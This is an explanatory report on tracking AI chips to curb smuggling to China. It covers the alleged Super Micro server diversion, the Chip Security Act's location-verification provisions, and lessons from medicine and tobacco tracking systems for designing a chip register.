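An AI chip leaves the factory with a serial number. The chip company's sales records show which server builder or distributor bought it, and the builder's records show who ordered the finished server. The companies keep these records separately. If the chip breaks, the manufacturer may learn from a warranty claim who has it now, but the owner of a smuggled chip can pay someone else to repair it.

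Export paperwork also records the intended user. A company that needs a licence must tell the Commerce Department where the chips are going and who will use them. A company that doesn't need one relies largely on what the customer tells it. Until recently, sales to Southeast Asia usually didn't need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note on the November rule, explains that Commerce added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Sales to buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

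The records usually stop at the first buyer or the user named in the paperwork. If that buyer resells the chips, the manufacturer may never hear about it. Nvidia offers its customers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in, but the customer has to switch it on, and a smuggler has no reason to do so.

A company in China can rent chips over the internet without moving them, and even a perfect record of chip locations would not reveal this. The November rule therefore requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. To enforce the rule, officials need to know who the data centre's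 customers are as well as where its chips are.

### How many chips go missing

There is no official count of smuggled AI chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips entered China in 2024 and 2025, far more than any published case can account for. Researchers could check this estimate by comparing a country's chip imports with the capacity of its data centres, but companies often keep both figures private, and empty space in a data centre could mean that the chips are late rather than stolen.

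In the Super Micro case, the Justice Department alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release, that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The only diverted amount in the press release is at least $510 million, for servers that went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though news reports often describe all $2.5 billion worth as diverted.

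Suppose an eight-chip server cost $400,000:

| | Value | Servers | Chips | Share of 450,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as diverted | $510 million | 1,275 | 10,200 | 2% |
| Everything the company bought | $2.5 billion | 6,250 | 50,000 | 11% |

If the estimate of 450,000 is roughly right, most smuggled chips went through other channels, even if every server in this case ended up in China. The number of servers is also uncertain. An FBI official quoted in the press release spoke of "hundreds of servers" diverted, but the release also mentions thousands of dummy servers standing in for the real ones.

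### The Super Micro case

Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang told executives at the Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, which delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

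As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an article that summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports a further allegation, that an auditor who should have been inspecting one site was being entertained elsewhere at Company-1's expense.

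| Record or check | What it was meant to establish | How the defendants allegedly defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and end-user papers | Who would use the servers | Company-1 falsely named itself |
| Data-centre leases | Whether Company-1 had room for the servers | Chang helped to produce false leases |
| Holds on shipments | Whether the growing orders made sense | Liaw and Chang had the holds lifted |
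| Super Micro's audit, August 2025 | Whether the servers were still there | They filled a warehouse with dummy servers |
| Commerce inspection, December 2025 | Whether the servers were still there | Sun and another broker put new labels and serial numbers on the dummies |

Before the Commerce inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the other broker using a hair dryer to loosen the stickers and move them. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the inspector was deceived.

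Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, whose chief executive says the three men deceived the company.

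If the allegations are true, better serial numbers would not have helped much, because the smugglers could move the stickers from one box to another. An inspector could have learned more by switching on a server and reading the serial numbers electronically from its chips, since a dummy has no working chips. This need not take long, because the inspector could test a random sample. If one server in ten were a dummy, testing 29 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and if all of them were dummies, testing one would be enough.

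The false leases might have been even easier to catch. A data centre that can run thousands of AI servers needs a lot of electricity, so an auditor could have asked the local power company whether Company-1 had a large enough connection. Compliance staff already had reason to doubt the orders, but people who profited from the sales could overrule them. The medicine wholesalers who ignored warnings had the same weakness.

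### Proposals for a chip register

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a chip register in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Later proposals differ mainly in when a company has to report and how much.

| Proposal | What someone reports | Who reports it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for each sale (*Superintelligence Strategy*) | The chips, the recipient and any planned transfers, before the sale | The seller | The licensing authority |
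| Chain of custody (Belfield; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*) | Each change of holder | The holder | The body that runs the register |
| Sample tracing (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*) | The paper trail of a chip picked at random | The firms that handled it | Whoever does the tracing |
| Chip Security Act, 2025 draft | Each exported chip's location and current user | Companies with export licences | The Commerce Department |

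A licence records what the seller and buyer plan to do, so it would have been a weak safeguard against Company-1, whose stated plans were false. But it would still give officials a list of chips to look for later.

A chain-of-custody register can also make the last recorded holder responsible for the chips. Suppose a distributor has 1,000 chips in the register and sells 400 to a data centre. The distributor remains responsible for all 1,000 until the data centre confirms receipt of the 400. This gives the distributor a reason to get the sale recorded promptly and the data centre a reason not to confirm chips that never arrived. If an inspector later finds only 300 chips at the data centre, its owner has to explain what happened to the other 100.

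Fining the last recorded holder works best when that holder has something to lose. Company-1 would have been the last recorded holder of $2.5 billion worth of servers, but a front company can close before anyone fines it. A regulator could require a deposit from new buyers, or make the exporter share responsibility for several years after the sale. Sharing responsibility would give a company like Super Micro a stronger reason to back its compliance staff.

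Sample tracing costs less because most chips generate no extra paperwork. It can also catch large schemes. If an agency traced 2% of all exported chips at random, it would have about an 87% chance of picking at least one chip from a smuggled batch of 100, and would almost certainly pick one from a batch of 1,000. But picking a smuggled chip is useful only if the agency then insists on seeing it, because the paperwork can look legitimate. The paperwork for Company-1's servers, for example, would have led to a real warehouse with the right labels in it.

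### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make exporters secure advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" before sending them abroad. Despite the name, this doesn't have to be part of the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July of that year, lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
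- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that all the chips under its control are accounted for
- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce decides can verify a chip's location with significant confidence

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version on 26 March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that quotes this version, Rehman (2026) explains that one of about four kinds of mechanism would be enough and that Commerce would decide which. The law's effect would therefore depend heavily on Commerce's choice.

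Certification suits cloud companies that run their own data centres abroad. The 2025 draft requires the company to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, so a server maker could not certify machines it had sold. For ordinary sales, the realistic options are inspections and signals.

The signal method relies on the fact that data takes time to travel. In a fibre-optic cable, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets an answer 10 milliseconds later, the greatest possible distance between them is:

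200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

The chip could therefore be in Malaysia but not in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, since otherwise another computer near Singapore could answer in its place. If a smuggler keeps the chip offline, the check shows only that it isn't answering, and someone has to find out whether it has been stolen, broken or switched off.

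The draft aims to discover diversion. It does not require anyone to build a hardware location device into the chip, and it states that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a "kill switch", or software that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

Two other parts of the draft resemble a register. A company with an export licence must promptly tell Commerce if it gets credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has been tampered with. The draft also allows Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and to require licence holders to supply the data, but Commerce does not have to create a register.

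The committee's text gives Commerce one year after the Act becomes law to require the first mechanisms. The original May 2025 bill allowed 180 days. Under the July 2025 draft, Commerce would also spend up to a year studying stronger methods and then have up to two more years to require any it chose. If the Act became law in December 2026 on that timetable, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and the stronger ones might not be due until December 2029.

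### Where the bill stands

The committee voted on the bill a week after the Super Micro charges. *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga, reports a 42 to 0 vote, but Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. By July, senators planned to add it and two other bills on chip exports to their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott supported the plan for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to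 Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the three bills needed.

The text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December, and the bill was not yet law on 9 December. According to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, the bill contains new limits on chip sales to China. The Commerce Department would have to refuse licences to export the most advanced chips to companies in China and other countries of concern. Shipments of certain chips to China could not exceed half the volume that goes to users in the United States. The report does not mention the Chip Security Act, and it is unconfirmed whether the final text includes the tracking rules.

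### The arguments over the bill

Supporters argue that better checks would let the United States export more chips. If officials could confirm that chips sold to Malaysia had stayed there, they would have less reason to refuse or delay the next sale. The July 2025 draft suggests faster licensing for chips with stronger security and directs Commerce to recommend looser export rules where the technology justifies them. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military.

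The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do what the bill requires. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of that interview, reports that Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

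Foster wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. His account is still plausible because the bill asks for fairly little. A company could comply through inspections alone, and Nvidia already sells a tool that can indicate which country a chip is in. The industry's objection is stronger against signals that have to work on millions of chips while skilled smugglers try to fake them. Nobody has published a test under those conditions, so it may be fair to call such signals untested, even if "infeasible" goes too far.

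Rehman, who has no legal background, argues the opposite, that the bill is too weak. The text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a buyer could prepare. The Super Micro allegations strongly support this objection, since Sun and the other broker allegedly had time to unpack dummy servers, change their labels and repack them. Commerce could solve the problem by requiring surprise visits, if the host country allows them and Commerce has enough inspectors.

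Cost is harder to judge because neither side has good figures yet. The 2025 draft would require the Commerce Department to study what stronger methods would cost, whether they would slow the chips down, and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat them. Inspections need staff and travel for every site, while a signal costs little per check once the software works, so large exporters may come to prefer signals even if the law lets them choose inspections.

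Foreign buyers may distrust any American chip that reports its location. A data-centre owner in Indonesia might worry that Washington could use the system to watch its business, or that a hacker could break in through it. The draft may reassure some buyers because it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches. It also tells Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it requires stronger methods. But buyers have to trust that neither Commerce nor a later law will go further, and Foster has said he plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, which would be checked before they could connect.

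The Chinese government has also criticised the plan to put the three bills into the defence act, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Beijing would object to anything that made smuggling harder, so its criticism is weak evidence of whether the tracking rules are well designed. Buyers in third countries matter more because they could switch to non-American chips. To address this risk, the July 2025 draft requires a yearly assessment of foreign competitors and lets Commerce waive the Act's requirements if extending US export rules to those competitors' chips fails to solve the problem.

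## Which lessons carry over to AI accelerators

AI chips should be easier to track than medicines or cigarettes, because there are far fewer of them, each is worth much more, and a few companies own most of them. But a register of reported sales would miss a smuggler who reports nothing. To catch one, officials would also need regular proof that holders still have their chips.

### Packs and chips compared

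*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates sales by five large designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). Its estimates for January to September 2025 total about 7.7 million chips, a rate of roughly 10 million a year. The EU tobacco system had registered 112 billion codes by February 2023, or about 30 billion a year. At that rate, it registers 10 million codes in about three hours.

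| | Medicine packs | Cigarette packs | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units a year | Probably under 14 billion (EU) | About 30 billion (EU system) | About 10 million (worldwide, 2025) |
| Value of one unit | About $2,900 for a bottle in the Gilead case, often far less | About €5 | About $4,000 to $43,000 for most models |
| Producers | Many, including contract plants | Four big multinationals and smaller firms | Five designers supply most computing power |
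| Holders | Over 116,000 pharmacies (EU), plus hospitals and wholesalers | Wholesalers and shops | Five companies own 71% of computing power |
| Useful life | Until a patient uses it or it expires | Until someone smokes it | Probably 3 to 6 years |
| Legal resale | Before it reaches the patient | Before it reaches the smoker | At any time, if export rules allow |
| What ends tracking | EU: decommissioning. US: the sale to the pharmacy | Delivery to the first shop | Nothing yet, but it should be retirement |

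The medicine figure is an upper limit because the EU database handles about 14 billion transactions a year and each pack normally needs at least one. The chip prices are Epoch AI's estimates, from $4,000 for Amazon's Trainium2 to $43,000 for Nvidia's B300, and exclude the rest of the server.

High prices make careful checks affordable. A $20 check would add less than 0.05% to the price of a B300, but would cost several times as much as a pack of cigarettes.

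A chip's long life makes tracking harder, because a register has to follow the chip for years while owners go bankrupt, sell equipment or send it for repair. The register also needs proof that a retired chip is out of use, because a dishonest owner could report a thousand chips as scrapped and then sell them. But officials can also check on a chip repeatedly over those years, which they can't do with a cigarette once someone has smoked it.

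### Few makers but many resellers

The American medicine rules were delayed by years, partly because each pharmacy had to wait for usable data from all its suppliers. A chip register would need far fewer data connections between companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so these five companies could register most of it.

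*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. That may be right about the software. But American medicine firms had successfully connected their systems in 2024 and still sent each other wrong data, so a chip regulator should allow time for testing with real shipments.

The published smuggling cases involve front companies, server resellers and smaller cloud firms, not the five big owners. Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of computing power to "Other" owners that it cannot fully break down. Like America's small pharmacies, these owners are numerous, and some have few staff to spare for paperwork. FDA exempted the small pharmacies, but a chip regulator that did the same would exempt the companies it most needs to watch. It should give them a simple web form instead.

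Nvidia has shown another way to get these companies to take part. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). A company whose chips are in high demand can impose such a condition without waiting for Congress.

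Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say what would happen to firms that refuse. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, about 3% of the number Nvidia sold in the first nine months of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Chips already in use are another problem. The FDA had to exempt medicine packs made before its printing deadline, but those packs soon ran out, whereas old chips will be around for years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting the last few years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders, and sending inspectors to suspicious sites.

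Old chips quickly become a small share of total AI computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that this capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, the chips in use when a register starts will supply about 30% of the total a year later and 9% after two years. A regulator could therefore start by registering new chips and add the older ones later.

### Who keeps the records

American medicine investigators collect records one firm at a time. The Megaspeed case shows why this would be a poor model for chips. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and Nvidia put the company on its block list the next month. But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found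 Megaspeed had imported Nvidia chips after that.

Megaspeed may have bought those chips from other sellers, or earlier orders may have arrived late. With a central register, an official could have looked up every reported sale to Megaspeed in one place, including sales by server builders. If sellers had to register a transfer before shipping, the register could also have stopped them from supplying a blocked buyer by mistake.

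However, a central register would contain valuable secrets. A rival who saw it could work out how fast a company was building data centres and perhaps when it planned to train its next model. Foreign buyers may also distrust an American register. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, draft US rules on chip exports would make applicants disclose sensitive commercial information, such as the purpose of a data centre, with little transparency in return. Chinese institutions have an interest in criticising such rules, but a data-centre owner in Malaysia might make the same complaint.

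A regulator could reduce the problem by collecting less data. To find a missing chip, it needs the serial number, the holder, the site and the date of each transfer, but not the price or the name of the AI model. The register should also log every search, as the European medicines databases do, so that an auditor can catch an official who looks up a company without good reason.

Foreign governments would still have to help, because an American agency cannot inspect a warehouse in Johor without Malaysia's permission. There are some signs of cooperation. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports growing investigations in both countries and charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. But members of the tobacco treaty promised to share data and most still lack a quick way to do so, which suggests that goodwill during a scandal is not enough.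 An agreement on chips should therefore name the officials who will answer requests and set a time limit for each reply.

### A chip that nobody scans again

European pharmacists scan about 90% of packs before patients take them home, so the scan will usually catch a fake whose code has already been used. A smuggled chip faces no such check, because its new owner in China can use it for years and has no reason to show it to an American official.

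Serial numbers become useful once someone finds the chip. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that after a rack of Nvidia GB300 servers was found in a Chinese data centre, Bloomberg traced it to the server maker Gigabyte. Gigabyte then said that a server found in Shanghai, apparently part of the same equipment, had been shipped to Malaysia (TechSpot, 2026, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*). An investigator would then know which Malaysian buyer to question first.

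Some made-up numbers show how little reported transfers would reveal. Suppose a register covers 10 million chips and companies report 2 million transfers a year. The seller and the buyer each file an entry, and clerical errors, such as a mistyped serial number, cause 0.5% of the pairs not to match:

2,000,000 × 0.005 = 10,000 false alerts a year

The assumed error rate is between the European medicines system's early rate of 3% and the 0.08% it had reached by December 2025. If each alert took two hours to clear, about 12 full-time staff could handle them all.

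Suppose a data-centre company sells 1,000 chips to a smuggler and neither reports the sale. The register has no entries to compare, so the sale triggers no alert and the chips remain listed at the data centre. The register still produces 10,000 alerts, all of them false. Smugglers could divert 100,000 chips this way without adding to that number.

This changes if holders have to confirm once a year that they still have each chip. That adds 10 million checks and, at the same error rate, about 50,000 false alerts. It could also expose real diversions. The estimate of 450,000 chips smuggled into China over two years works out at 225,000 a year. If all of them had been in the register, the result would depend on how many confirmations the smugglers could fake:

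| Rule | False alerts a year | Diverted chips flagged | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported transfers only | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Yearly confirmation too, smugglers fake 90% | 60,000 | 22,500 | 27% |
| Yearly confirmation too, smugglers fake half | 60,000 | 112,500 | 65% |

Even if only 27% of alerts were real, that would be a far higher share than in the European medicines system, where one alert in 560 would be real under the most generous of the earlier assumptions. The share is higher for chips because smuggled chips seem to be much more common than fake medicines in pharmacies. If the smuggling estimate is ten times too high, the 27% falls to about 4%, which would still justify an investigation.

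A signed form would be weak confirmation of a company's stock, because a company that hides a sale will probably lie on the form too. The form would still have some value because prosecutors could charge the company over the false statement, as they did with the false documents in the HIV medicine case. But officials also need evidence that is harder to fake, from surprise inspections or from the chips themselves.

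A refusal can also be informative. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company stopped supplying Megaspeed after Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Under a confirmation rule, such resistance would raise an alert in the register that every other seller could see.

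With yearly confirmation, a smuggler would have about six months on average before the next check. Quarterly confirmation cuts that to about six weeks but produces 200,000 false alerts a year instead of 50,000. A regulator could check the million riskiest chips every quarter and the rest once a year, for about 65,000 false alerts. It could also group the alerts by site, since one firewall fault might stop a thousand chips from confirming at once.

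### Other ways to get computing power

Unlike cigarette smugglers, chip smugglers who can't get the genuine product can't open their own factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at the more advanced sizes (below 14 nanometres), and argues that this makes a register easier to enforce.

But a smuggler can trick a legitimate factory into making chips for them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. A register that began with the exporter would miss such chips. The EU tobacco rules address a similar risk by requiring factories to order codes before production, and a chip register could likewise require the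 factory to report how many chips it made and for whom.

Buyers in China can also buy Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei sold 600,000 of them in the first nine months of 2025, with about as much computing power as 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s. If smugglers bring in 225,000 chips a year and each is as powerful as an Nvidia H100, smuggling adds over 40% to the computing power Huawei supplies. Stopping the smuggling would therefore matter, though it would also send more customers to Huawei.

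Renting chips remotely is the easiest way around a register, because the chips never move. In Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. CSIS wants cloud companies to check who their customers are, much as banks do. Tracking of medicines and cigarettes has no real counterpart to these checks, because each pack has one user, whereas a data centre can switch a chip from one customer to another within minutes.

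If tracking makes smuggling harder, some of the demand will probably move to rented chips. China's access to computing power would then fall by less than smuggling did. An official who looked only at smuggling could overestimate the drop in access, just as a tobacco official could misjudge cigarette use by counting only genuine packs.

### Reports, signals or both

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose between inspections, company certificates and signals from the chips. A signal could be a good way to confirm possession because it comes from the chip rather than from a form. It would also be cheap. CSIS estimates that a global network of 100 to 500 servers to time the signals would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or 25 cents to $1.25 per chip if spread over 10 million chips.

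CSIS is nevertheless sceptical of the idea. Many data centres cut their chips off from the internet for security, and big cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that sends no signal may still be there. Signals are also imprecise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates, according to Voltgrid News, that signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, so a chip could move to another company's building across town without anyone noticing.

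Older chips are another gap. According to the same article, Nvidia says only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the signed reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on. Epoch AI estimates that 37% of the AI chips Nvidia sold in the first nine months of 2025 were from an earlier generation.

Critics also say that smugglers could fake the signals by routing them through other computers, as *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues. That works against a system that checks only internet addresses, but not against one that times the signal, because a detour would only add delay. To defeat the timing check, a smuggler would have to copy the chip's secret key and answer from a permitted country, which is much harder but perhaps possible for a government. The campaign group CAIS Action Fund points to working prototypes on Nvidia chips, which support the basic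 method but do not show that it can resist an attack using a copied key.

Signals and reports have different weaknesses:

| What happens | Reported transfers alone | Signals alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holder secretly sells chips, which then go offline | No alert | Silence, which could also mean a fault | Silence, and a named holder who must explain it |
| A holder reports a sale to an invented buyer | Alert, if the buyer must confirm with proof of identity | No alert until the chips move or go silent | Alert |
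| Chips move to another firm's building nearby | No alert | Probably no alert | Probably no alert |
| Police find a smuggled chip | The last reported holder | Possibly where it last answered | The holder and possibly the place |
| A Chinese company rents the chips | No alert | No alert | No alert |

Relying only on reported transfers would be weaker than relying only on signals, because reports depend on the honesty of the people with most to hide. Signals alone would be better at detecting that chips had disappeared, but an official would still need a basic register of which chips should respond and whom to call when they don't. Reports and signals work best together, with inspections for older chips, offline data centres and buildings that stand close together.

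The bill already contains part of this combination. According to the March 2026 text that Rehman quotes, Commerce would have to write a rule requiring a report whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Companies would get a reasonable time to check or repair it first, but they would have to explain missing confirmations. Hoefer warns that honest firms would spend their time reporting false positives, and the 50,000 alerts in the example suggest his concern is reasonable. A second automatic check a few days later could clear many of these alerts before anyone had to report them.

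### Design choices and the evidence for them

The experience with medicines and cigarettes supports six choices for a chip register, some much better than others.

| Choice | Evidence from medicines and cigarettes | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic confirmation | Neither system notices a pack that its holder secretly sells to a smuggler | Strong evidence of the gap, but nobody has tested the remedy |
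| Producer liability | Genuine packs fell as a share of EU seizures after manufacturers agreed to pay | Weak, because counterfeiting also grew |
| Independent control of data | Tobacco companies choose firms that store their data, and some of those firms have industry links | Moderate, with no proof of tampering |
| Early access for investigators | Gilead waited six months for one bottle's sales history | Fairly strong, but from a few cases |
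| Staged deadlines | FDA limited one delay to firms that had set up connections or tried to | Moderate |
| Published measures of success | The EU has registered over 200 billion tobacco codes and published no results | Strong evidence of the need |

Producer liability has the weakest evidence, but the argument for it is stronger for chips than for cigarettes. A company that is liable only for what it knows has a reason not to check its buyers closely, and Huang's defence rested on what Nvidia knew. In his prepared statement, he said the company had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. Gioino reports that, according to a senior Democrat, Huang later agreed that some chips had reached China. House Republicans said he could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed.

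A fixed charge for every smuggled chip that officials find would remove that reason. Its size matters, because the expected cost to the company is:

charge × chance that officials find the chip

If the charge equals the $43,000 price of a B300 and officials find 5% of smuggled chips, the expected cost is $2,150 a chip. Nvidia might treat that as a business expense. A larger charge would have more effect but could punish a manufacturer that a convincing front company had deceived. Reducing the charge for manufacturers that report a diversion themselves would be fairer and would encourage them to share what they find.

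Independent control matters for the same reason. Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's own tool, and Nvidia has not said whether Commerce will see its data other than during audits. A company that might have to pay for missing chips should not be the only one counting them. Nvidia could keep running the software if an outside body received each report at the same time as Nvidia, which is how the EU's central copy of tobacco data works.

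Investigators should be able to search the register without asking the seller first, because a request can reveal whom they suspect. They also need to warn companies. Nvidia says it never received a formal warning about Megaspeed, and Scott has asked Commerce for a list of the letters it uses to tell companies they need a licence to supply a particular customer. A warning should come with an order to hold the goods, so that a firm cannot sell off its suspect stock as Scripts Wholesale did.

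Deadlines could follow the supply chain, starting with chip designers and factories, then server builders and distributors, then data centres. Among data centre operators, small foreign cloud firms should come first, unlike small pharmacies in the United States, which came last. Any extension should go only to companies that can show they have tried to comply.

Officials could also get a better measure of how well tracking works for chips than they have for tobacco. Nobody has a list of every cigarette in Europe, so researchers estimate illicit trade from litter. With a chip register, inspectors could draw a random sample. Belfield suggests random audits to catch diversion, arguing that inspectors need not check every chip because a data centre needs so many to train a leading model. The same audits could estimate how much diversion there is. If inspectors looked for 1,000 randomly chosen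 chips and could not find 20 of them, the missing share would be about 2%, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point.

The first audit should take place before the new rules apply, to give later ones the baseline that the EU lacks for cigarettes.
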